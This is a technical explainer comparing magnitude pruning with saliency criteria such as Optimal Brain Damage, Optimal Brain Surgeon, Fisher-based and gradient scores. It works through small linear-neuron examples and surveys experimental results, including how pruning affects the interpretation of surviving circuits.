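# Magnitude pruning versus saliency-based criteria for deciding which weights to remove

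## What a pruning score has to decide

Pruning removes weights from a neural network, usually after training, so that fewer connections do the same job. It dates from the late 1980s, when networks had tens or hundreds of weights. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues surveyed more than 300 papers in *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) and found methods that shrink networks by a factor of 10 to 100 without significant loss of accuracy. Most of these methods need a rule for choosing which weights to remove. The simplest is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Cheng, Zhang and Shi point out in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) that this rule assumes small weights have the least influence on a network's output. Other rules try to estimate that influence from data.

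### One small network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, and adds up the products. Most neurons then apply a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative sums with zero. A layer is a set of neurons working side by side, and a network is a stack of layers. A single neuron with three inputs and no nonlinear step is enough to show the main ideas:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

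Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, either 1 or −1, and x₃ is either 10 or −10, independently of the other two. That gives four training examples. The right answer is half of x₃. Training has stopped at w₁ = 2, w₂ = −2 and w₃ = 0.5, where w₁ and w₂ cancel each other and every prediction is correct.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Here it is half the squared error, averaged over the four examples, and it equals 0. The gradient lists the first derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. At the end of training, all three entries are 0. If training had stopped early at w₃ = 0.4, the entry for w₃ would be −10, so a small increase in w₃ would lower the loss.

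The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. Its diagonal entries give the curvature for each weight, which in this network is 1 for w₁ and w₂ and 100 for w₃. The off-diagonal entries describe interactions between weights. The entry linking w₁ and w₂ is 1 because their inputs always move together, and the entries linking either of them to w₃ are 0.

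A mask is a list with a 0 for each weight to remove and a 1 for each weight to keep. Sparsity is the share of weights removed. The mask 0 1 1 removes w₁, the first of three weights, so the sparsity is one third.

### Removal cost

The removal effect of a weight is the exact increase in loss when that weight is set to zero and nothing else changes. In a network this small, we can compute it for every mask.

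| Weights removed | Mask | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0 1 1 | 2 |
| w₂ | 1 0 1 | 2 |
| w₃ | 1 1 0 | 12.5 |
| w₁ and w₂ | 0 0 1 | 0 |
| w₁ and w₃ | 0 1 0 | 14.5 |
| w₂ and w₃ | 1 0 0 | 14.5 |

The smallest weight is the most expensive one to remove, because it multiplies the largest input. Magnitude pruning would remove it first.

A real network has too many possible masks to list in a complete table. As Hoefler and colleagues note, testing every way of removing k weights out of n means testing "n choose k" networks, which is about 10²⁹ for 50 weights out of 100. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) define the ideal mask as the one that raises the training loss least for a given number of parameters kept. They could search for it exhaustively only in a toy image classifier with ten filters per layer (a filter is a small block of weights that the network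 slides across an image). There are only 252 ways to remove half the filters from one of its layers.

Measuring each weight's removal cost separately needs only n tests, but the results do not add up. In the table w₁ and w₂ cost 2 each, and removing both costs nothing. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, give the general form. Near the end of training, where the gradient is close to zero, the cost of removing weights i and j together is approximately

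½wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ + ½wⱼ²Hⱼⱼ + wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ

where H is the Hessian. For w₁ and w₂ this comes to 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The last term is the interaction, and a list of single removal costs leaves it out.

The interaction can also go the other way, and even a perfect measurement of each weight on its own can then lead to the wrong mask. Suppose a duplicated version of the network has weights 2, 2 and 0.25, with targets to match. Removing each weight alone now raises the loss by 2, 2 and 3.125, respectively. Choosing the two weights with the lowest values, w₁ and w₂, raises the loss by 8, whereas removing w₁ and w₃ raises it by 5.125.

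In *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) found that removing one neuron changes how much the others matter. They switched off each neuron of a small digit classifier in turn and recorded the exact change in error. Performance fell from the start when they removed neurons in the order of that one ranking, but when they recomputed the ranking after every removal, they could remove 40–70% of the neurons with little effect and no retraining. They removed whole neurons from networks of about 100, so these percentages are weak evidence about single weights in large networks, but the dependence between removals applies there too.

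### Scores as cheap substitutes

A saliency score is a number meant to estimate a weight's removal cost, and the weights with the lowest scores go first. The main families differ in the information they use:

- Magnitude scores use only the weight's size.
- Second-order scores, beginning with Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, add the curvature of the loss.
- Gradient scores such as SNIP combine a weight with the slope of the loss, and can be applied before training.
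- Movement scores favor weights that move away from zero during fine-tuning, whatever their size.
- Activation-based scores such as Wanda, designed for large language models, combine a weight's size with the typical size of the input it multiplies.

Some later methods score sets of weights. Yu and colleagues start from a candidate mask and swap weights whenever doing so lowers the estimated increase in loss from removing the whole set. *Fast as CHITA* (Benbaki, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats choosing the mask and adjusting the surviving weights as one optimization problem.

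The full Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so second-order methods approximate it. Many use the Fisher information, an average of squared gradients of the log-likelihood (the log of the probability the network gives to the correct answer). Hoefler and colleagues explain that the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian when the network's predicted probabilities match those in the data, which is nearly true of a well-trained network but not of an untrained one.

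### Schedules, ranking and retraining

One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights in a single step. Iterative pruning removes some, retrains the network, rescores the remaining weights and repeats. Removing 20% of the remaining weights per round leaves about 11% of the original weights after ten rounds. Iterative magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values each round, and often resets the rest to their values from earlier in training before the next round.

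Recomputing scores during pruning matters because removing one weight can change the effect of removing another. In the cancelling network, removing w₂ at the start raises the loss by 2, but removing it after w₁ lowers the loss by 2. A second argument for pruning in small steps applies to any score based on derivatives. Derivatives describe the loss near the current weights, and a large cut moves far away from them.

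Despite these arguments, iterative pruning does not always outperform one-shot pruning in experiments. Cheng and colleagues found iterative pruning generally better in their tests. Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot vs. Iterative*, found that one-shot pruning can do better at low sparsity, particularly in convolutional image classifiers, and that iterative pruning does better at high sparsity and with second-derivative scores. They retrained until validation accuracy stopped improving, which probably helped one-shot pruning because it has a larger drop in accuracy to recover from.

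A method must also set which weights it ranks together. Ranking within each layer removes the same share from every layer, or a share set in advance for each. Ranking across the whole network applies one threshold everywhere, so some layers lose far more than others. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) shows that this choice can greatly affect accuracy even when weights are scored by magnitude in both cases. The paper prunes a network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types and has only 192 weights in its first layer. Removing the smallest 80% of weights in every layer left the first layer with 38 weights and cut 46% of its filters off from the input. Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally, fell from 0.542 to 0.271 after fine-tuning. Ranking weights across the whole network, at the same total sparsity, lowered macro-F1 by 0.013.

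In his repair experiment, recomputing the averages stored in the network's normalization layers, without changing any weights, also recovered most of the lost performance. The 38 surviving weights could therefore still support a working detector, and much of the damage came from how fine-tuning had changed those averages.

Ranking weights across the whole network can remove an entire layer if all its weights are small. To prevent this, *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) proposes dividing each squared weight by the sum of squares of the weights in its layer that are at least as large. The largest weight in every layer then gets the highest possible score, so every layer keeps at least one connection.

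Retraining, the last step in most methods, adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones. This makes the immediate increase in loss from removing a weight a weaker predictor of the final result. In the duplicated network, removing w₁ raises the loss by 2, but retraining can raise w₂ from 2 to 4 and bring the loss back to 0. Removing w₃ raises the loss by 3.125, and retraining cannot undo this increase because no other input carries the same information.

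Feng and colleagues trained about 37,000 models to see how well the loss just after pruning predicts accuracy after retraining. They measured this with Kendall correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and should be clearly negative if a low loss leads to high accuracy. The correlation was −0.51 when they removed half the filters in the toy network's first layer, but 0.02 in ResNet56, a much deeper image classifier. This is strong evidence against using the loss just after pruning to predict final accuracy, although they mostly removed whole filters, and in the larger networks they compared randomly drawn masks. A very low loss may still be a useful signal, since only about a quarter of the ResNet56 masks ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss, but in VGG19, another image classifier, the share was 71%.

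### Reading the surviving connections

Pruning for compression succeeds if the network is smaller and about as accurate as before. Pruning to understand a network requires more, because people then read the surviving connections as its mechanism and take a missing connection as a sign that the mechanism works without it. Hoefler and colleagues note that pruning research in the 1980s already reported more interpretable networks, but they leave open whether that holds for networks with millions of weights.

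Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a reading in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one identifiable computation. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the string. Across their tasks, they checked that the circuits could perform the task with every other node frozen at its average value, and that deleting the circuits badly damaged performance.

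Removing weights from a network that has already learned to use them all may not give the same benefit, because a network can be compressed successfully without becoming easier to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned an image classifier with Wanda and with magnitude pruning. At 70% sparsity, Wanda doubled a measure of how cleanly the weights divide into separate groups. But the circuits behind individual classes grew slightly from their original average of 15% of all nodes. The increase was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points with Wanda and 2.12 points with magnitude pruning. The circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had thinned out the whole network. Fine-tuning without pruning also enlarged the circuits, though by less.

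A pruning score can distort the reading in three ways, which for short can go by the names gaps, clutter and rewiring.

A gap appears when pruning removes weights that the computation needs. Magnitude pruning creates one in the cancelling network by removing w₃, which leaves two large weights on two irrelevant inputs and a prediction that is always 0. Gaps usually show up as a higher loss if the loss is measured before retraining. Zhang found gaps in a real network by pruning it without retraining and then restoring removed weights. Restoring those in a class's original circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere.

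The opposite error is clutter, which means keeping weights that the computation does not need. The cancelling pair w₁ and w₂ is clutter, but exact scores for removing one weight at a time would not expose it, because each weight would score 2. Clutter does not show up in the loss either, because idle weights do not reduce accuracy. Finding it requires deleting the surviving weights, both individually and together, and checking whether anything changes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit search left a few nodes with a negligible effect on the task, and they removed such nodes by hand before interpreting the circuits.

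Rewiring happens when retraining after a bad removal builds a different mechanism. After the duplicated network loses w₁ and retrains, its predictions are perfect and depend on x₂ and x₃ alone. The reading is then accurate for the pruned network but wrong about the original, which also used x₁. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, deliberately produced a similar effect. From language models trained to label names in text, they removed the half of the neurons most strongly associated with place names. In one model, DistilBERT, the F1 score for labeling names fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then returned to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The concept had moved, largely into earlier layers. A sensible score would avoid removing such neurons. The experiment therefore shows what retraining can do after a severe mistake, but it doesn't establish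 how often ordinary pruning causes rewiring.

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a model fine-tuned on corrupted data relearned its original mechanism for picking a later year when it was retrained on clean data. No weights had been removed, so the model could still recover that mechanism. A pruning mask can make such recovery impossible, and accuracy after retraining does not show whether it has. Checking requires comparing the retrained network with the network before pruning.

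## Magnitude and second-order scores derived from the loss

Directly measuring the effect of removing each weight takes one test per weight. In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla showed in *Optimal Brain Damage* how to estimate all these effects at once from derivatives of the loss at the trained weights. They accepted that small weights matter least, other things being equal, but their score also accounts for the curvature of the loss, which usually differs between weights.

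### Expanding the loss around the trained weights

A Taylor expansion predicts how a function changes near a point from its derivatives at that point. Let δ be the list of changes that pruning makes to the weights, with one entry per weight. The loss then changes by approximately

Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (last sum over i ≠ j)

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. The first sum comes from the slope of the loss, the second from each weight's own curvature and the third from interactions. In matrix notation the two Hessian sums together are ½δᵀHδ. The approximation leaves out all terms with three or more factors of δ.

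Setting weight k to zero means δₖ = −wₖ. Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) reduces the expansion to one term per weight by assuming that:

- training has converged, so the gradient is zero and the first sum disappears;
- the loss is quadratic over the whole distance from wₖ to zero, so the omitted terms are zero too;
- interactions are negligible, so removing several weights costs the sum of their separate costs.

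The score is then

sₖ = ½Hₖₖwₖ²

The cancelling network has weights 2, −2 and 0.5 and curvatures 1, 1 and 100, so its scores are 2, 2 and 12.5. Each score is exactly the increase in loss from removing that weight alone, because training had converged and the squared error of a linear neuron is a quadratic function of its weights.

The match is exact even though w₁ and w₂ interact strongly, because an interaction term multiplies the changes in two weights and is zero when only one of them changes. The third assumption causes error only when several weights are removed together. *CoCurve* (2026), which presents a method for removing whole units from language models, proves that OBD's error under the quadratic model is then exactly the sum of the interaction terms among the removed units. In the duplicated network, leaving out these terms makes OBD predict an increase in loss of 4 instead of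 8 for removing both w₁ and w₂.

The convergence assumption can fail even when only one weight is removed. If training of the cancelling network stops at w₃ = 0.4, OBD gives w₃ a score of 8, but removing it raises the loss by 12. The difference of 4 is the slope term that OBD omits, which is the gradient of −10 times the change of −0.4. *WoodFisher* (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) shows how to keep this term when pruning networks that have not fully converged.

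The quadratic assumption is the hardest to check, since pruning moves a weight all the way to zero. It can fail for weights in consecutive layers. Suppose the prediction is a·b·x, with a = b = 1, x equal to 1 or −1, and a target of x. Removing either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, which OBD predicts correctly. Removing both also raises it by only 0.5, because the prediction is already zero once one weight is gone. The quadratic formula predicts an increase of 2, even with the interaction between the weights included.

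The assumption seems to hold for moderate pruning in larger networks. Le Cun and colleagues found that the summed scores predicted the loss of their digit classifier well until they had removed about 30% of its weights. Singh and Alistarh compared predicted and actual loss as they pruned each of three layers in ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 300,000 weights, to 50% sparsity. Their quadratic model, which includes interactions between weights, followed the actual loss closely in all three layers.

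For OBD, Le Cun and colleagues compute every diagonal entry of the Hessian in a backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. For one training example, a weight's curvature is its squared input times the curvature of the loss with respect to the neuron's sum, which is why w₃ scores so high in the cancelling network.

### Adjusting the other weights

OBD scores assume that the other weights stay fixed when one is removed, but retraining usually follows and changes them. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included this change in the score. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), also assumes convergence and a quadratic loss, but it uses the full Hessian. It scores a weight by how much the loss rises when that weight is removed and the remaining weights are adjusted to keep the rise as small as possible.

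Finding that adjustment means minimizing ½δᵀHδ over all changes δ that bring weight k to zero, which is the condition δₖ + wₖ = 0. The standard tool for minimizing under a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, an unknown number λ that multiplies the condition and joins it to the quantity being minimized:

½δᵀHδ + λ(δₖ + wₖ)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every entry of δ is zero. This gives

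Hδ + λeₖ = 0, so δ = −λH⁻¹eₖ

where eₖ is a list with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. The changes are therefore proportional to column k of the inverse. Entry k of δ is −λ[H⁻¹]ₖₖ, and it must equal −wₖ, so λ = wₖ/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ. Substituting this value gives the change in all the weights and the resulting rise in loss:

δ = −(wₖ/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ) H⁻¹eₖ

sₖ = wₖ²/(2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ)

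This score estimates the increase in loss from removing a weight and adjusting the others to compensate, rather than from removing the weight while the others stay fixed. It can never exceed the OBD score, because the minimization also considers leaving the other weights unchanged.

The OBS formula is the OBD formula with 1/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ in place of Hₖₖ. In a single linear neuron with squared error, Hₖₖ is the average square of input k, and 1/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ is the average square of the part of input k that no weighted sum of the other inputs can reproduce. Removing a large weight on a large input can therefore add little to the loss if other inputs carry the same information.

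This lets OBS remove both weights in the cancelling pair. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the Hessian has no inverse, but adding a tiny constant to its diagonal makes it invertible. The OBS score of w₁ is then almost 0, whereas removing w₁ without adjusting w₂ would raise the loss by 2. Removing w₁ with OBS moves w₂ from −2 to almost 0, so w₂ can then be removed with almost no effect on the loss.

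In the duplicated network, the same calculation removes w₁ and moves w₂ to almost 4, as retraining would. OBS can therefore rewire a network without retraining, so interpreting the surviving connections requires comparing them with the original weights.

The adjustment also depends more heavily on the quadratic assumption than the OBD score does. In the chain a·b·x, a small increase in b can offset a small decrease in a. The quadratic model extends this to a = 0 and b = 2 and predicts no rise in loss, so with the same tiny constant the OBS score is almost 0. But when a is zero, the chain's output is zero whatever b is, and the loss rises by 0.5, as OBD predicts.

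### Magnitude as a special case

Suppose the Hessian is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that every weight has the same curvature c and no two weights interact. Every diagonal entry of the inverse is then 1/c, and both scores become

sₖ = ½cwₖ²

If all weights have the same curvature and do not interact, the Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) score is the squared weight times a constant. The constant does not affect the ranking, so the weights with the lowest scores are the ones with the smallest absolute values. When OBS removes a weight, it leaves the others unchanged because the off-diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are zero. Hassibi and Stork describe magnitude pruning as this special case of OBS. If the curvatures differ but the weights still do not interact, OBS reduces to Optimal Brain Damage (OBD).

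Equal curvature is a strong condition because curvature depends on the units of the input. If x₃ in the cancelling network is rescaled from ±10 to ±1, w₃ must grow from 0.5 to 5 to give the same predictions, which changes it from the smallest weight to the largest. Its OBD score stays at 12.5, because its curvature falls from 100 to 1 as w₃² rises from 0.25 to 25. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (Berman, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general objection that rescaling a layer's weights can reorder a magnitude ranking without changing the network's function.

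### Three weights and three different choices

Take a linear neuron with weights 0.5, 1 and 1, trained to a perfect fit. The average squares of its inputs are 16, 1 and 2, and the average product of x₁ and x₃ is 5. The other average products are zero. With half the squared error as the loss, these averages are the entries of the Hessian:

H₁₁ = 16, H₂₂ = 1, H₃₃ = 2, H₁₃ = 5

The loss is exactly quadratic, so the costs below are exact too.

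| Weight removed | Its size | Rise in loss, no adjustment (OBD score) | Rise in loss, best adjustment (OBS score) | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4375 | w₃ rises from 1 to 2.25 |
| w₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| w₃ | 1 | 1 | 0.21875 | w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.8125 |

Magnitude pruning removes w₁, OBD removes w₂ and OBS removes w₃.

The OBS result for w₃ can be checked by hand. The rows and columns for w₁ and w₃ form a two-by-two block of the Hessian, with determinant 16 × 2 − 5² = 7. Inverting the block gives [H⁻¹]₃₃ = 16/7 and [H⁻¹]₁₃ = −5/7. The score is 1/(2 × 16/7) = 7/32, or 0.21875. The change in w₁ is 5/16, which takes it from 0.5 to 0.8125. This change helps make up for removing w₃ because x₁ and x₃ tend to move together, and the best prediction of x₃ from x₁ is 5/16 of x₁. No other input carries any of the information in x₂, so changing the other weights can't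 make up for removing w₂.

Each method leaves a different pair of weights, and each pair suggests a different mechanism. After magnitude pruning, the neuron appears not to use x₁, its largest input. After OBD, it appears not to use x₂, the only input with no substitute. OBS keeps one weight for each independent source of information, which is probably the best summary possible with two weights, but it makes x₁ look more important than it was before pruning.

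The table also shows that OBD's advantage over magnitude pruning can disappear once the surviving weights adjust. Before adjustment, removing OBD's choice raises the loss by 0.5, and removing magnitude's choice raises it by 2. After adjustment, the increases are 0.5 and 0.4375. With retraining, magnitude would therefore make the better choice in this example, even though it is the crudest score and OBD measured the increases before adjustment exactly.

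Three weights are the fewest that can separate OBD from OBS. With two weights, write a and b for the curvatures and c for the interaction. The diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are b/(ab − c²) and a/(ab − c²), so the OBS scores are

s₁ = ½aw₁² × (ab − c²)/(ab)

s₂ = ½bw₂² × (ab − c²)/(ab)

With two weights, the OBS scores are the OBD scores multiplied by the same factor, because each weight can compensate equally well for the other's removal. Both methods therefore rank the weights in the same order. Hassibi and Stork illustrate their method with an error surface over two weights and note that OBD and OBS remove the same one, but this must happen in any two-weight example. In the three-weight example, w₁ and w₃ share a factor of 7/32 and keep their order, but the factor for w₂ is 1, so both drop below it.

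### Which method leaves the lowest loss

Hassibi and Stork claim that magnitude pruning leaves at least as much error as OBD, and OBD at least as much as OBS. They limit the claim to the error before retraining and to the quadratic approximation. The losses in the three-weight example follow this order, at 2 for magnitude pruning, 0.5 for OBD and 0.21875 for OBS.

For the removal of a single weight, the claim follows from the definitions. OBD picks the weight whose removal raises the loss least when the other weights stay fixed, so magnitude pruning can at best tie with it. OBS picks the smallest increase in loss over all weights and all adjustments to the remaining weights, including no adjustment. But only OBS gets to adjust the remaining weights in this comparison. In the example, removing OBS's choice without an adjustment raises the loss by 1, twice as much as removing OBD's choice.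 If all three methods get the best adjustment, OBS still ranks first for a single removal, but either OBD or magnitude pruning can rank second.

The ordering can fail even before retraining when a method removes several weights based on a single ranking. In the duplicated network, OBD scores w₁ and w₂ lowest, so it removes the pair whose removal increases the loss most. Magnitude pruning removes w₃ and one of the others, which increases the loss less.

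OBS scores can mislead even more badly when used this way. The two lowest in the three-weight example belong to w₃ and w₁, and they add up to about 0.66. Each score is low only because the other weight could compensate. *S³* (2026), a framework for pruning in structured patterns, gives the OBS score for removing a whole group of weights at once:

½uᵀM⁻¹u

Here u is the vector of weights in the group, and M is the block of the inverse Hessian for those weights. For w₁ and w₃ the result is 5.5, more than eight times the sum of their separate scores. Removing w₂ and w₃ would increase the loss by only about 0.72.

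The original OBS procedure avoids this mistake by removing one weight, adjusting the rest and recomputing the inverse Hessian before choosing again. After w₃ is gone and w₁ has risen to 0.8125, the new scores are about 5.28 for w₁ and 0.5 for w₂. OBS therefore removes w₂, ending with the pair whose removal raises the loss less. The adjustment also moves the network to the minimum of the quadratic model with the removed weight fixed at zero. The gradient for the surviving weights is zero there, which is necessary for the next score to be valid. OBD doesn't adjust the surviving weights when it removes one, so the network is retrained between rounds.

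A large network has too many weights to remove one at a time, so Singh and Alistarh rank all the weights by OBS score, remove the lowest and add up their separate adjustments. In the three-weight example, this would remove the pair whose joint removal raises the loss substantially. Singh and Alistarh describe the method as a practical approximation, and found that recomputing the inverse during pruning improved accuracy. Yu and colleagues instead adjust all the remaining weights jointly, after using a swapping search to choose which weights to remove.

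### Building the inverse Hessian from gradients

Inverting a matrix with n rows by standard methods takes on the order of n³ operations. Hassibi and Stork use less computation by building the inverse from the training examples one at a time. Let X be the gradient of the network's output, not of its loss, for one example. With half the squared error as the loss and a single output, the Hessian has two parts. The first is the average of XXᵀ, the matrix of products of every pair of entries in X. The second multiplies the error on each example by the second derivatives of the output. Hassibi and Stork drop the second part because the errors of a well-trained network are small.

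Each of the P training examples then adds one table, XXᵀ/P, to a running total. A standard formula, known as Sherman–Morrison, gives the inverse of the new total from the inverse of the old one:

new H⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹X)(H⁻¹X)ᵀ/(P + XᵀH⁻¹X)

The procedure starts from I/α, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. For each example, it computes X, multiplies it by the current inverse to get a correction, and subtracts that correction from the inverse. After one pass through the data, the result is the exact inverse of H + αI. The constant guarantees that an inverse exists, even for the cancelling network. It also penalizes large adjustments, for which the quadratic approximation is least reliable.

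With n weights, processing one example takes on the order of n² operations, so a full pass over P examples takes about Pn². In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a follow-up to the original paper, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues give the same figure for every pruning step and put storage at about n²/2 numbers, since the matrix is symmetric. Le Cun and colleagues' digit classifier, with 2,600 weights, would need about 3.4 million numbers. A network with a million weights would need 500 billion, or 2 terabytes at four bytes each.

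To save memory, the follow-up paper kept only the five directions in which the estimated loss was flattest. This cut computation about tenfold, but on three small logic problems it left 1.7 to 2.8 times as many weights as full Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) did.

Later methods mostly save memory by ignoring interactions between distant weights. Singh and Alistarh divide the weights into blocks and compute a separate inverse for each, using a few hundred gradients. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million weights, blocks of 1,000 weights reduce the matrix from about 650 trillion entries to 25.5 billion. They justify the blocks by observing that the largest entries of a Hessian tend to lie on its diagonal. But Hassibi and Stork had found many off-diagonal entries comparable to the diagonal ones in all their small networks. The results with blocks partly support Hassibi and Stork, because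 accuracy after pruning ResNet-20 rose steadily as the blocks grew from 20 weights to 37,000. *The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (2022) applies the same recursion in blocks to a language model. It updates the inverse as each gradient arrives, so it doesn't have to store all the gradients.

Changing the loss also shrinks the problem. Layer-wise OBS prunes one layer at a time and measures the squared change in that layer's output. As *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) explains, the Hessian then splits into identical blocks, one for each neuron, and each block contains the average products of the layer's inputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs a single matrix of about 17 million entries, however many neurons it has. SparseGPT, a pruning method for large language models, builds on this simplification. However, the score no longer measures the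 network's loss, so a change in the layer's output counts the same whether or not later layers use it.

### The Fisher information as a stand-in

Networks that choose among classes usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct answer. For a yes-or-no question where the network gives "yes" a probability of p, the follow-up by Hassibi and colleagues changes each example's contribution from XXᵀ to

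XXᵀ/(p(1 − p))

This is the Fisher information of the prediction. If the answer is drawn from the network's own probabilities, it is "yes" with probability p and "no" with probability 1 − p. The gradient of the log-probability is X/p for "yes" and −X/(1 − p) for "no". Averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself over the two answers gives XXᵀ/p + XXᵀ/(1 − p), which equals the expression above.

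Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) set out the general relationship between the Fisher matrix and the Hessian in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. For the usual losses, the Fisher matrix equals the part of the Hessian that OBS keeps and omits only the part that depends on the network's errors.

Berman and colleagues show that, for small changes δ in the weights, ½δᵀFδ measures how far the network's predicted probabilities move, where F is the Fisher matrix. This measure doesn't depend on the correct answers, and it has no slope term even if training stopped early. In the cancelling network stopped at w₃ = 0.4, the score of 8 underestimates the rise in loss, which is 12, but it is exactly half the average squared change in the predictions. The change in predictions may be more relevant than the change in loss to someone who wants to know what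 the existing network does, including its mistakes.

In practice many methods use the empirical Fisher, which replaces answers drawn from the network with the correct answers in the training data. It needs only one gradient per example, but Kunstner and colleagues stress that it is a different matrix from the Fisher. With squared error, the gradient of the loss is the error times X, so each example's contribution is multiplied by its squared error. In the fully trained cancelling network all errors are zero, so the empirical Fisher is zero and every weight gets a score of 0, although the true curvatures are 1, 1 and 100. If training stops at w₃ = 0.45, every error has size 0.5 and the empirical Fisher is the Hessian divided by 4. This constant factor changes neither the ranking nor the OBS adjustment. When errors differ between examples, however, the scores are distorted because the examples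 with the largest errors dominate them.

Kunstner and colleagues argue that the conditions under which the empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice. Singh and Alistarh reply that the gradients for individual examples did not vanish in their well-trained networks. In small image classifiers, they also found that the empirical Fisher and the Hessian had similar patterns and differed mainly in scale, even after a single pass through the training data. They judged this similarity by eye, on networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. The finding therefore supports using the empirical Fisher to rank weights but doesn't guarantee that it will work for large networks.

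*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation further by replacing the Fisher diagonal in the OBD formula with the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already keeps for every weight. Adam squares the average gradient of a batch of examples, whereas the Fisher diagonal averages the squared gradients of individual examples. Adam's running average also includes gradients from earlier weight values. When 75% of the weights of VGG-13, an image classifier, were removed, Adam's average did slightly worse than the Fisher diagonal and much better than random removal. The paper did not compare it with magnitude pruning, which would have been a harder test. The Fisher diagonal took only 2.5 seconds to compute in that experiment, so avoiding this computation matters mainly for larger models or when the training data is no longer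 available.

Berman and colleagues did make the comparison with magnitude, using the true Fisher diagonal. Their basic score is the weight's absolute value times the square root of its Fisher entry. Squaring it and dividing by 2 gives the OBD formula, so both rank weights identically. They pruned two small architectures on two image datasets, without retraining, and averaged the share of the original accuracy that survived over all sparsities from 0 to 100%. For a vision transformer classifying small color photographs, the results were:

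| Score | Average share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Fisher entry alone | 0.484 |
| Magnitude | 0.678 |
| Both combined, computed once | 0.751 |
| Both combined, recomputed at each step | 0.791 |
| Both combined, with the Fisher entry averaged along each weight's path to zero | 0.791 |

Scoring weights by curvature alone did much worse than scoring them by size alone, because it protects weights that are already close to zero. The last two rows are also relevant to the quadratic assumption. Averaging the Fisher entry along each weight's path to zero took more than four days and did no better than recomputing it at each step, which took 37 seconds. At least in this network, the curvature along a weight's own path to zero seems to matter less than how removing other weights changes that curvature.

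Magnitude sometimes did better than the loss-based scores. On handwritten digits, a simple fully connected network kept 0.891 when the combined score was computed once and 0.907 with magnitude, though recomputing the combined score raised its result to 0.924. Singh and Alistarh found a larger failure in ResNet-20, where a diagonal Fisher score did worse than magnitude at every sparsity above 30%, while their version that included interactions between weights did better than both.

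## Gradient and movement scores

Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) and Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) leave out the gradient of the loss because it is zero once training has converged. A slightly older family of scores relies almost entirely on that gradient. Training computes the gradient anyway, so these scores add little computation. They can rank weights before, during or after training.

### Skeletonization and Karnin's score

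Mozer and Smolensky (1989), in *Skeletonization*, looked for neurons a network could do without. They argued that large outgoing weights are a poor guide to a neuron's importance, because the effects of those weights can cancel, the neurons they feed may already be saturated, or the neuron's own output may vary so little that a constant could replace it. They wanted to estimate how much removing each neuron would increase the network's error without testing every neuron separately.

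Their shortcut multiplies each neuron's output by a gate α. The neuron works normally at α = 1 and has no effect at α = 0. Its relevance is

−∂E/∂α at α = 1

where E is the error. This takes the slope at the "on" end of the gate and extends it in a straight line to the "off" end. The gate itself never moves. The derivative fluctuated strongly during training, so they used a running average made of 80% of the old average and 20% of the new value.

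In one test, a network had four inputs but needed only the first, which always matched the right answer. The others correlated with the answer at 0.6, 0.2 and 0. After training, the average weights on the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, while their relevance scores were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02. Magnitude pruning would also have kept the first input longest. But someone reading the weights would conclude that the network relies on the first three inputs, even though removing the second or third has a negligible effect.

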